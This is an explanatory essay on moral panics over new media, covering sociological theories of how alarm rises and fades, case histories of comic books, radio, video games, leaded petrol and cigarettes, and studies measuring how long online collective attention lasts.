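# Moral panics about new technology, and whether outrage over social media and AI fades

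## What a moral panic is, and how panics over technology are said to run

A moral panic is a burst of public alarm in which people treat something as a threat to society's values, out of proportion to the evidence. British sociologists developed the idea around 1970, in studies of drug users and rowdy teenagers. Writers on technology later adopted it because new media have caused this kind of alarm for centuries. Critics worried about reading addiction when novels became popular in the 1700s, and film, radio, television, smartphones and chatbots later raised similar fears. Most of the older fears now seem slightly silly, which makes it easy to conclude that public alarm over a technology fades quickly, and that alarm over social media and artificial intelligence (AI) will too. Testing that conclusion requires knowing whether earlier alarm did fade quickly and, if so, what exactly faded.

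The word "outrage" blurs at least four things:

- *Collective attention* is how much a whole population looks at, posts about or searches for a topic at a given time. Researchers count searches, posts, page views or news articles.
- *Moral outrage* is anger at a perceived moral wrong, together with the wish to blame or punish someone for it.
- *Concern* is the worry people report when a survey asks them about a subject. A person can report a great deal of it about something she has not thought of for months.
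- *Salience* is how high a subject ranks among the things people think about or vote on. Someone may be worried about AI and still vote on the price of food.

Rules belong alongside these four, because a law or an agency keeps operating after the anger behind it has gone. Rules also don't simply follow public concern. *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities*, an article on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, draws on 268 scholarly histories of American policy since 1945. It reports that major new laws, executive orders, agency rules and court decisions were no more likely when the public ranked an issue as the country's most important problem.

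### Folk devils and the five criteria

The founding case of moral panic began with minor disorder at Easter 1964, when groups of teenagers scuffled and broke windows at Clacton, a seaside town in the east of England. Similar weekends followed at other resorts. The press sorted the teenagers into Mods, who wore sharp clothes and rode scooters, and Rockers, who wore leather and rode motorcycles. One newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history", and there were rumours that troops were standing by. Some five years later, the public had almost forgotten both groups.

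Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) studied the public reaction to the fights between mods and rockers more than the fights themselves. In his account, a condition, an episode or a group of people comes to be seen as a threat to society's values, and the mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions, accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities find ways to cope. The condition then disappears, continues out of sight, or gets worse and becomes more visible. People who cite the definition tend to leave out that last possibility, along with Cohen's remark that some panics change law and social policy while others survive only in folklore.

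The *folk devil* of the title is the figure who takes the blame, a visible reminder of what the rest of us should not be. Cohen thought that panics help create folk devils, because heavy coverage and policing harden a loose group into a deviant one and attract recruits, whose behaviour then draws more coverage. Criminologists call this deviancy amplification. Thirty years later, introducing the third edition, he judged this link the weakest in the book. The sociologist David Garland agrees that it does not always hold. In *On the concept of moral panic* (2008), he points out that a panic can also halt the behaviour or turn it into something else, as when a stigmatised group organises politically. The idea applies only partly to machines, because a chatbot cannot take on the identity of a villain, although the company that sells it and the young people who use it can.

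In their 1994 textbook *Moral Panics*, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the narrative into a checklist that became standard. An episode counts as a moral panic if it shows five features. The first is *concern*, or heightened anxiety about some conduct or event, which may appear in editorials and campaigns as well as in surveys. The second is *hostility* toward the people held responsible, and the third is a broad *consensus* that the threat is real. The fourth is *disproportionality*, which means that the alarm exceeds the real threat. The fifth is *volatility*, which means that the alarm erupts suddenly and can fade just as fast.

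Garland thinks the list leaves out what makes a panic moral, which is that the people sounding the alarm treat the conduct as a symptom of deeper decay. He gives the example of an opposition politician who, after a run of gun killings in London in February 2007, blamed a collapse of authority and listed binge drinking, asthma and poor foreign-language skills among Britain's other failings. People alarmed by a medium often do the same, treating the device as a sign of everything that seems to be going wrong with childhood.

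He also doubts that consensus is still common. In 1964 a fairly unified establishment spoke through a handful of newspapers. Now the accused have their own defenders and media, so a panic may turn into a lasting quarrel between two camps. Alarm that has become part of party or cultural identity is less likely to die down.

Volatility makes it hard to use moral panics to study how long alarm lasts. Cohen considers a permanent moral panic a contradiction in terms, because a panic is by definition "a splutter of rage which burns itself out". The claim that moral panics fade is therefore true by definition, and is not evidence about public alarm in general. An alarm that lasted twenty years would not be counted, since nobody would call it a panic.

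Cohen discusses two British murders of 1993 that show what such a sample misses, because the one that in his view never became a full panic had the greater effect on policy. When two ten-year-old boys killed the toddler James Bulger, intense soul-searching followed at once, much of it about violent videos. Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies of a horror film that the boys were supposed to have watched. Police checks later found that they had seen neither that film nor anything like it. The killing of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager stabbed by white youths at a London bus stop, produced a slower reaction. Cohen thinks it fell short of a full panic partly because the police were hard to cast as folk devils. After six years of campaigning, a judicial inquiry reported and found institutional racism in the police. British police have treated that report as a turning point ever since.

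Cohen admitted that his first explanations of why panics end were guesswork. He suggested that people might get bored, or that worries might go out of fashion as clothes do. The danger might also fade after the press has raised too many false alarms, or people might accept the information and absorb it into ordinary life.

### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs offered a fuller answer in the same year, without assuming that the alarm was mistaken. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) was about the environment, then a newly fashionable cause, but Downs meant his "issue-attention cycle" to cover most domestic problems in the United States.

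It starts in the *pre-problem stage*, when a bad condition exists and may alarm a few experts, but the public pays no attention. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public notices them. Then a dramatic event, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, brings on *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*. People are shocked but confident that the country can fix the problem quickly without reorganizing society. The third stage is *realizing the cost of significant progress*. A real solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from many people, because the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit them. For example, cars cause traffic and smog, but millions of Americans like having cars.

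That realisation blends almost unnoticeably into the next stage, the *gradual decline of intense public interest*. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Most feel a mixture of these. Meanwhile, the public is usually discovering another issue, which attracts attention because it is new. In the last stage, the *post-problem stage*, the original issue gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest. Unlike at the beginning, there are now institutions and programmes that governments created when interest was at its height, and these almost always persist. Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to receive more attention and effort on average than one the public had never discovered.

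Anthony Downs thought that only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle. These problems harm a minority (usually under 15% of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not very exciting in themselves once the dramatic pictures stop. A popular technology that hurts some of its users fits this description fairly well, since most owners like the device and do not want to give it up.

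Downs had only his own impression of how public interest moved, with no measurements. To look for the cycle in government activity, the political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity, either at the height of public concern or just after it. In the areas where they could compare the periods before and after, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before. They called the cycle asymmetric because activity fell after the peak but not back to its starting level.

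Policy areas differed widely from the average. Welfare had 8% of its recorded changes in the 1950s, 40% in the 1960s and 28% from 1970 to mid-1982. Transportation went from 17% to 31% and then to 19%, barely above where it started. Both men concede that reorganisation is a loose proxy for policy, because an office's structure can change while its work stays the same. Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency of Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, as one that had survived the public's loss of interest. Congress replaced it in 1975 and closed the successor in 1981, though Head Start, the preschool programme the office launched, still runs.

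### Orben's Sisyphean cycle

Neither of these theories is specifically about technology. In the 1990s the Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner proposed the narrower term *media panic* for cases where a new medium is both the thing people fear and the channel through which they argue about it. Adults argue in emotional and polarised terms, largely about children, and many of these adults are teachers, librarians or critics with a professional stake. The panic also depends on each generation forgetting the medium that frightened the last one.

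In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes that forgetting as part of a full cycle in which psychologists also play a role. She named the cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll a boulder uphill for ever and watch it roll back down.

The first stage of her cycle is *panic creation*. It draws on both moral panic in Cohen's sense and technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that people can do little to steer it. In one survey she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force nobody can stop. As a device fills children's leisure time, adults connect it with whatever trend already worries them, such as teenage violence in the television age or teenage depression now. The link is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that the real damage will take longer to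 show.

In *political outsourcing*, politicians take up the cause. Standing up for children against a large company makes good headlines, and attacking a medium is easier than tackling poverty or racial injustice, as the campaigns against comic books showed. Politicians leave scientists to find the answer by commissioning research.

Researchers then start over, in the stage Orben calls *wheel reinvention*. The field grew up around practical worries and has no agreed theory, so little that psychologists learned about radio or television carries over to smartphones. Researchers first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Later they ask which children are affected, by what content, and whether unhappy children might simply use the device more. By then a new device has arrived, and funding and prestige move to it.

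The final stage is *no progress; new panic*. She draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that nobody knows what harm a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time the harm is clear, so much of society has adjusted to the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Research that takes a decade therefore tends to produce findings too late to be useful.

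In this account, alarm about one technology ends when the next one arrives. Evidence did not calm the public in any of the cases Orben reviews, from radio to social media; people moved on to worrying about something else. The historians she draws on disagree about the pace, with some seeing interest in the old medium collapse and others seeing it fade over a longer period. None of this is based on continuous measurement of what the public felt. If the cycle holds, though, polls should show that concern about social media dropped as chatbots became the new worry.

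Orben does not dismiss the worries. She thinks a seriously harmful technology will eventually appear, and she wants governments to act sooner on incomplete evidence, then monitor and correct their policies.

### The "tech panic cycle" as an argument against regulation

A nearly identical curve can support the opposite advice. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Grady and Castro, analysts at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that argues against early regulation of new technology, applied such a curve to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images on request. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, they describe four stages. In *Trusting Beginnings*, few people know the tool and fears are low. In *Rising Panic*, campaigners exaggerate its dangers, partly to raise money, and threatened industries, politicians and journalists in search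 of clicks join in. In *Deflating Fears*, the public uses the tool and sees its merits. In *Moving On*, the campaigners have found something newer. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in Rising Panic, short of the peak, and urged lawmakers to pause any new rules aimed directly at it until the last stage.

Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers of the 1920s blamed jazz records for suicide and murder, and a physician in Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. These stories show that people can be very wrong about a new medium, but all three examples are technologies already known to have turned out well. The cycle doesn't allow for alarms that prove right, such as those over leaded petrol and cigarettes.

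The paper's histories also conflict with the idea that a panic fades and leaves nothing behind. The American musicians' union, alarmed by records, stopped its members from recording in 1942 and ended the ban only in return for royalties. Britain's film censors went from two rules in 1913 to seven by 1926, and after a scare over horror videos in the 1980s Parliament made it illegal to supply a video that the censors had not approved. Grady and Castro allow that some past risks were real and that "society and markets often adapted" to reduce them. If alarm helped prompt those changes, the absence of harm does not show that the alarm was excessive. The paper's advice on timing also faces Collingridge's problem, because a government that waits for the last stage will be regulating something people already depend on.

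In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) followed Dutch news coverage and public opinion on ChatGPT through most of 2023 and found no clear sign that a moral panic was under way.

### Who decides what is out of proportion

Disproportionality is the most disputed of the five criteria. Calling a reaction disproportionate requires knowing how large the threat is and how strong a reaction it deserves. The usual complaint is that sociologists knew neither and used the term "moral panic" to dismiss worries they did not share. The criminologist P. J. Waddington made this complaint in 1986 against *Policing the Crisis*, a 1978 study by Stuart Hall and colleagues that treated British alarm over street robbery as a moral panic. Waddington disputed both its reading of the robbery figures and its view of how people ought to feel about violent crime. Simon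 Watney, writing about AIDS in 1987, went further and argued that sociologists never measure a reaction against reality itself, only against their own picture of it.

There is some evidence for the complaint. Garland observes that scholars seldom apply the label to a cause they sympathise with. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several leading experts on moral panics declined to use it, although the reaction met most of the criteria. Garland attributes this mainly to tact, given how many people had died. He also describes how Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that scares were exaggerated, set out to debunk the one over child pornography on the internet. Jenkins found that the material was plentiful and worse than he had imagined, and he wrote a book calling for more public concern.

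Cohen replies that some claims can be checked with ordinary methods. If about 200 people a year make false asylum claims, a newspaper that describes the country as flooded with bogus asylum seekers is exaggerating, whatever one thinks about immigration. He grants that such checks have limits, because people are reacting partly to something symbolic, and nobody can put a figure on the moral gravity of an act. He also insists that calling a reaction a panic does not mean that what people are reacting to is imaginary. Garland similarly argues that evidence can settle a good deal about how common some conduct is and how much damage it does, but that people will still disagree about how wrong it is. He adds that anyone who calls a reaction excessive must have some idea of what a fitting one would be, and that scholars of panics hardly ever say what theirs is.

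Both men also treat overreaction as half of the subject. The other half is denial, where people ignore or explain away something that ought to disturb them. Cohen went on to study public indifference to torture and massacre, and wrote that he would gladly stir up something like a moral panic about them.

These replies work best for conduct that has already happened and that people can count, but much of the harm feared from a new technology lies in the future. Critics who called the alarm over comic books a panic had decades of comic-book readers to go by. Someone who says the same of generative AI a few months after its release is making a forecast, which may prove as wrong as the alarm it dismisses.

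## Comic books, radio and video games: what the case histories show

The American campaign against comic books ended about seventy years ago, and historians have since been able to read its chief accuser's private files. They can therefore check his evidence as well as his public statements.

### Comic books

Cheap comic books of new stories first appeared in 1935. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) estimated that average monthly circulation rose from nearly 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953. By the spring of 1954 publishers were printing over 30 million crime and horror comics a month, about a fifth of their output, and any child with ten cents could buy one. The report retells seven of the stories. In one, "Orphan", a girl of eight or ten shoots her father and frames her mother and her mother's boyfriend, who both die in the electric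 chair, and she winks at the reader in the last panel.

Americans were already anxious about teenage crime. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, *Newsweek* reported in 1955 that the national crime rate had risen 33.4% since 1940, largely because of teenagers. Comics had spread over the same years. Carol Tilley, who studies comics and librarianship at the University of Illinois, wrote on Boing Boing in 2013 that more than 95% of elementary-school-age children read them regularly, so nearly all young offenders would have been comic-book readers, like nearly all other children.

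Teachers, librarians, judges, police officers, clergy and pharmacists joined the campaign. The loudest campaigner was Fredric Wertham, a German-born psychiatrist in New York who began speaking out against comics in 1948 and published *Seduction of the Innocent* in 1954, in time for the Senate hearings. He argued that crime comics corrupted children and wanted the government to restrict sales to the young, though he opposed outright censorship. According to Tilley on Boing Boing, he defined crime comics so broadly that a shoplifted necklace or a cowboy bleeding after a fight was enough, and the definition covered both *Superman* and *Classics Illustrated*.

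Public anger over comic books first peaked in 1948. The national association of prosecuting attorneys called for laws against selling crime, sex and horror comics to juveniles, some communities passed ordinances, and in July a group of publishers adopted a six-point code with a seal of approval. Only 12 major publishers joined, producing a third of the comics on sale. Dell stayed out because, as its vice-president Helen Meyer later testified, the makers of crime comics would have used Dell's reputation as an umbrella. Other publishers resigned, some of them unwilling to meet the standards. By 1950 nobody was checking the comics against the code, but the remaining members kept printing the seal, and some of the crime and horror comics shown at the Senate hearings carried it. Meanwhile the number of titles grew from about 300 to over 650 in three years, and public alarm returned, stronger than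 before.

The hearings took place in New York over three days in April and June 1954, with television cameras present. The chairman, Robert Hendrickson, opened by saying that this was "not a subcommittee of blue-nosed censors". The remark is in WNYC's archived broadcast, *Senate Subcommittee on Juvenile Delinquency*.

The expert evidence that comics caused delinquency was weak. Judges cited young offenders who blamed comics for their crimes, but behavioural scientists gave this little weight because children could not be expected to understand their own behaviour. Most of the experts thought comics were unlikely to make a well-adjusted child delinquent. Harris Peck, who ran the mental health service of a New York City court, thought they might encourage a child already heading that way. Wertham held that normal children suffered most. He said he had studied thousands of children and used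 comparison groups, but he never published the figures. The sociologist Frederic Thrasher had already objected in 1949 that neither Wertham nor anyone else had acceptable evidence that comics did, or did not, have a significant connection with delinquency.

The senators agreed that nobody had settled the question. They called for studies that followed the same children over several years, and conceded that individual researchers could not afford them. But they would not wait for the results before acting. They wrote that publishers should drop everything that might harm children, not only what had been proved harmful, and warned of "other ways and means" if the industry failed to police itself.

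By then the industry had acted. On 26 October 1954, six months after the first hearing, publishers adopted a new code that banned horror comics, and hired a former New York magistrate to oversee the inspection of every comic before it went to press. Congress passed no law. The introduction to History Matters' *Code of the Comics Magazine Association of America, Inc* explains that bills failed in many states, partly because the Supreme Court had struck down a state ban on crime magazines in 1948.

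The campaign subsided once the goriest comics had left the newsstands, but the Code lasted much longer. Reviewers paid by the industry enforced it for nearly sixty years, by the historian Amy Kiste Nyberg's count, although it weakened well before the end. Publishers relaxed the rules in 1971 and 1989. Changes in distribution also gave creators ways to sell comics without the seal, according to Syracuse University Libraries' *The Comics Code Authority*. Marvel left in 2001. The last two members, DC and then Archie, left in 2011, and DC switched to age ratings. By then the seal on the cover of *Superman* had shrunk to a tiny stamp, as the comics critic Paul Gravett shows by comparing issues from 1955 and 2011. He also warns against treating the Code as the only cause of the decline of American comic books.

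### What Tilley found in Wertham's files

Wertham died in 1981, and the Library of Congress kept more than two hundred boxes of his papers closed to nearly all researchers until 2010. Tilley went there that year to look for the letters he said librarians had sent him. She found perhaps a dozen. While typing out his case notes, she noticed that the children's words did not match those in his book.

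The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* gives several of her examples. Wertham quoted a 13-year-old boy, in counselling for the sexual abuse of another boy, as a *Batman* fan who saw himself and the other boy in Batman and Robin. According to the notes, the boy preferred *Superman*, *Crime Does Not Pay* and war comics, and the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham split the remarks of one 15-year-old, Carlisle, among what appear to be five boys aged 13 to 15, and left out Carlisle's comment that he had learned about robbery from the movies. He blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old girl, Dorothy, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had a reading disability and had run away from home. He also did not mention that he had never met Dorothy, who was a colleague's patient.

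Tilley published her comparison in 2012 and concluded that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence" (quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric*). The book is therefore unusable as a source, but that doesn't prove comics were harmless, and the question is as unsettled as Thrasher left it in 1949. The senators would have learned little even from an honest account of Wertham's cases, because his patients were children already in trouble and he never showed how much their reading differed from that of other children.

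Her article appeared 58 years after the hearings and a year after the last publishers dropped the seal, so exposing the bad evidence could not have ended the alarm or the Code.

### Video games

On 9 December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games. They focused on *Mortal Kombat*, in which a winning fighter could tear out a beaten opponent's heart, and *Night Trap*, in which filmed actors played young women stalked by hooded attackers. Lieberman then introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission, which would step in if the industry's own system fell short. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which began work in September 1994.

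Senators had used the same threat in 1954, with a similar result. The new board was less restrictive than the Comics Code, which probably explains why it has aged better. The Code's reviewers could keep a story off the newsstands, whereas the board puts an age rating on the box without changing the game.

The argument over violent games continued after the ratings were introduced. On 20 April 1999 two students at Columbine High School in Colorado murdered twelve students and a teacher. Both were keen players of *Doom*, a shooting game released in 1993, and politicians and some of the victims' relatives blamed violent games. President Clinton ordered a federal study of how companies marketed violent entertainment to children. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reported that game companies routinely aimed games rated 17 and over at younger children. Campaigners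 now wanted legal bans on sales of violent games to minors. Indianapolis and St. Louis County passed restrictions first, and several states followed.

California followed in 2005 with a law against selling or renting certain violent games to minors. It covered games that let the player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, if they also met tests of offensiveness borrowed from obscenity law. Sellers faced fines of up to $1,000. The industry sued before the law could take effect, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

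Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, held that video games are speech. A state that restricts speech because of its content must show a compelling need and restrict no more than that need requires. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, and asked the justices to accept the legislature's prediction that one existed. Scalia refused because this test puts the burden of proof on the state, and uncertain evidence is not enough to meet it.

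He was scathing about the research, most of which came from the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. Nearly all of it was correlational, and the experiments recorded small effects in the minutes after play. In one experiment, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified that the effects were about the same size as those of television violence, and that researchers found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny or looked at a picture of a gun.

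The senators of 1955 and the justices of 2011 had similar evidence, with experts disagreeing about the effects. They reached opposite results because the senators thought possible harm was enough to demand change, while the justices did not think it was enough to justify a law. *Brown* did not find that violent games are safe. Scalia acknowledged that they might be a problem and that perhaps none of the justices would let their own children play them. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, listed studies on both sides and admitted that he could not say whether the ones supporting him were right.

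Politicians have continued to raise concerns about video games. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, President Trump summoned game executives to the White House, and he blamed violent games again after two mass shootings in August 2019. By then some of the worry had moved from violence to compulsive play. The World Health Organization recognised "gaming disorder" in 2019, and in 2021 China limited minors to about three hours of online games a week. Complaints about games have continued for more than a quarter of a century, though each burst of attention was short.

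### The War of the Worlds

Critics of radio in the 1930s took their most famous example from a panic that hardly happened. On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's dramatisation of *The War of the Worlds*, told partly through mock news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The next day's newspapers reported nationwide terror, and textbooks later repeated the story.

During the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast, a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households and found only 2% listening to the play, according to Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow in Slate (2013). Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, estimated in 1940 that six million people had listened and that about 1.2 million of them were "frightened" or "disturbed". He relied heavily on a survey compiled six weeks after the headlines about a panic, and its audience figure was more than double any other. He defended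 the survey because it reached homes without telephones, which the ratings services missed. That is a reasonable argument for a larger audience, but it doesn't show that frightened listeners fled. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, conclude that on a generous reading fewer than 50 Americans were panicked enough by the broadcast to flee outdoors.

Letters from listeners also suggest that the country was not terrified, although the people who wrote them were not a random sample. *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"* (Potter, 2003) records that 1,086 of the 1,770 people who wrote to the main CBS station were complimentary, as were 91% of those who wrote to Welles's company.

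In *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (BBC News, 2011), W. Joseph Campbell traces the story of a national panic to wire services that generalized from scattered anecdotes. Historians infer that competition from radio for news and advertising gave newspapers a motive to print it, but the thin sourcing is visible in the newspapers themselves. Press coverage is the usual evidence for past panics, and in this case it greatly exaggerated the event.

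The false reports then caused real alarm about radio and children. Salon's *America's original fake-news outrage* (2015), an excerpt from a book by A. Brad Schwartz, describes how Senator Clyde Herring of Iowa responded to the broadcast by promising a law to have officials review radio scripts. He had already been worried about crime dramas and frightening bedtime programmes, and the broadcast gave him an opportunity to act. Many parents who wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, complained about *Gang Busters* or *Little Orphan Annie*, and some had apparently not heard Welles's play.

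Most newspapers dropped the story within a day or two. The networks informally promised the FCC's chairman not to use fictional news flashes again, but the commission issued no rule and punished nobody. The legend lasted longer. Over the years more and more people claimed to have heard the broadcast, and CBS, which had good reason to advertise its power over an audience, celebrated it.

### What ended the alarms, and what stayed

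Fears about a medium usually faded without anyone settling whether they were justified. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Parents have since turned their attention to newer media, and Orben remarks that many today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play. Attention had shifted in the same way by 1909, when the *New York Times* reported that the police, who used to regard dime novels as the worst school for crime, now thought moving pictures were worse. The senators who investigated comic books described them as one part of an inquiry that also covered radio, television and films.

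One panic doesn't follow another as neatly as Orben's cycle suggests. Complaints about films and radio overlapped. Henry James Forman's bestseller *Our Movie Made Children* came out in 1933, the same year the *Times* reported that parents' groups thought radio was making children neurasthenic, or nervously ill. Nearly forty years separate the comic-book hearings from those on video games. The evidence in these histories also comes mostly from people who wrote letters, gave speeches or testified, so it shows when campaigners changed targets but not whether the average parent stopped worrying.

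How long the rules lasted is easier to document. The Supreme Court upheld film censorship in 1915 and did not reverse itself until 1952. The Comics Code lasted more than half a century after the campaign that produced it, and the video game ratings are still in use after three decades. In the American cases, the rules that lasted longest were the ones industries wrote for themselves under threat of legislation. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so courts could strike down California's video game law but had no power over the Comics Code. Welles's broadcast led to no serious threat of legislation, and the network only made a promise.

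### What lists of past panics leave out

People who argue that the current alarm will pass often cite a list of such cases. *Moral Panic to Permanent Law* (K D, 2026), a post for an advocacy group that campaigns against online censorship, covers comic books, horror videos, rock lyrics and video games. It concludes that the hysteria always fades, and that lawmakers worried about social media and AI are repeating the pattern. Scalia's similar list in *Brown* ran from dime novels through films, radio dramas and comic books to television and music lyrics, with Wertham's warning about Superman in a footnote. He took much of it from a brief by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes such regulation.

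These cases are on the lists because the fears look foolish now, so the lists can't show how often alarm turns out to be foolish. Justice Samuel Alito made a related objection in *Brown*, although he voted to strike the law down as too vague. He warned his colleagues against assuming that a new technology is basically the same as an older, familiar one, since its effects on society may become clear only with time.

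The outcry over leaded petrol would have looked like another moral panic that faded. In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey who were making tetraethyl lead, a new additive that stopped engines knocking, began to hallucinate, and five died. Newspapers called the product "loony gas". New York City and several other places banned it, and the manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General studied drivers and garage workers for some months and in January 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed, and public interest lapsed for about forty years.

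Henderson was right about leaded petrol. Lead from exhaust damaged children's brains for decades, and the United States did not finish removing it from petrol for ordinary road vehicles until 1996. Yet in 1935 the alarm could have been listed as a panic, because it had a lurid nickname, an excited press and an expert committee that found nothing. It had lasted about fifteen months, much less than the campaign against comics, so an alarm can fade quickly even when the danger is real.

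The cigarette scare is an even closer comparison because it peaked just before the comic-book hearings. Magazine articles in 1952 and 1953 linked smoking to lung cancer, and sales per adult fell for two years. In January 1954 the tobacco companies ran advertisements in hundreds of newspapers, disputing the evidence and promising to pay for research. Smokers then returned, many of them to filter tips, and consumption per adult rose until 1963. In 1954, defenders of both comics and cigarettes could say that nobody had proved any harm. The public lost interest in both dangers, even though smoking was killing very large numbers of people.

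A defender of the lists can reply that lead and tobacco are poisons, whereas the panics concern media, and fears about media have proved right much less often. Scalia's examples give this some support, since all are forms of expression and researchers have found it hard to show that any of them causes crime. But the reply depends on which group a new technology belongs to. A chatbot produces words, like a book, and is also a product whose maker can change how it behaves towards each user. Classing it with comic books assumes much of the answer to whether fears about it are justified.

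A fair sample would need a rule for choosing cases that does not depend on how they turned out. It might cover every consumer technology that reached half of American homes during the twentieth century, or every product on which a congressional committee held hearings. Researchers would measure the alarm over each one in the same way, and people who did not know how much alarm there had been would judge the harm.

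Some technologies in such a sample would have caused harm without causing alarm. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator gases introduced around 1930, seemed perfectly safe until chemists worked out in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Researchers would have to classify other cases, probably including violent video games, as unsettled. They would also need to account for harms that people prevented by acting on the warning.

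Neither K D's list nor Scalia's meets these conditions. Both lists also leave out alarms that have not yet died down, which makes the typical alarm look shorter than it is.

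## Measurements of how long online attention lasts

Historians rely on letters, hearings and newspapers to judge how long an alarm over comics or radio lasted. Online, people leave a dated record whenever they post, search or click, so researchers can see when collective attention to a subject rose and fell, though not whether people were angry or worried.

### How long a single story lasts

One of the first large measurements came from Digg, a website where users voted for news stories and the most popular ones moved to the front page. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, followed the votes on 1,110 front-page stories minute by minute. They assumed that votes grow in proportion to the votes a story already has, because people who like it pass it on, and that this growth slows as the story's novelty fades. Their model is $N_t = (1 + r_t X_t)N_{t-1}$, where $N_t$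 is the number of votes after $t$ minutes, $X_t$ is a random growth rate and $r_t$ is the story's novelty, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Novelty fell below 0.03 after three hours. Half of the novelty a story would ever have, added up minute by minute, was gone after 69 minutes.

Digg's layout probably accounts for part of that speed. Newer stories usually pushed a story off the front page within one or two hours, so the 69-minute figure reflects both readers losing interest and readers no longer seeing the story. Wu and Huberman expected the figure to vary between media, and it varies widely. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) reports a median half-life of 5.3 days for hurricane hashtags on Twitter, meaning that use of the hashtag halved in that time. A single rate of decay fit the larger storms poorly, and a mixture of a fast and a slow rate fit better. This may be because bystanders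 lose interest quickly, while people living with the damage or working on the recovery keep posting.

News coverage of disasters lasts a little longer. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 online articles published around twelve American disasters and attacks between 2019 and 2025, including the Uvalde shooting and the Maui wildfires. On average, coverage peaked five days after the event and returned to its usual level after ten. The data end after thirty days, so they exclude later coverage of trials or anniversaries.

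The biggest news stories can run for weeks. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) identified 98 *media storms* in 4.2 million articles published by American news outlets between April 2020 and December 2021. A story counted as a storm if coverage lasted at least a week and at least five outlets gave it 3% or more of their output over three days. The storms lasted a mean of 15 days and a median of 11. Most peaked within the first few days, but 13 peaked on day 15 or later, and eight of those were building up to a scheduled event such as a verdict, an election or a vote in Congress. Coverage of the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who murdered George Floyd, peaked on its 48th day, when the jury found him guilty almost eleven months after Floyd's death.

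A burst of attention seldom leaves a larger audience. *Evaluating the effect of viral news on social media engagement* (Sangiorgio, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) compared European news outlets' engagement on Facebook and YouTube in the two to six weeks before and after a viral post. Most viral posts brought no significant increase, and the increases that came quickly faded sooner.

### Whether attention is speeding up

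Each of these studies covers a single period, so none can show whether such lifetimes are getting shorter. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, compared different periods within seven datasets. They followed only the most popular items in each dataset, because they wanted topics that a whole society had noticed.

| Source | Years | What they counted | Did it speed up? |
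|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2013–2016 | Daily uses of hashtags in the hourly top 50 | Yes |
| Google Books | 1870–2004 | Yearly uses of common phrases of one to five words, per book | Yes, but it slipped back after 1990 |
| Films | 1980–2018 | Weekly US box-office takings per cinema | Yes |
| Google searches | 2010–2017 | Weekly searches for top terms, such as songs, cars and people | Yes |
| Reddit | 2010–2015 | Daily comments on the most discussed posts | Yes, levelling off after 2013 |
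| Physics papers | 1990–2015 | Monthly citations of well-cited papers | Hardly |
| Wikipedia | 2012–2017 | Daily views of the most visited articles | No |

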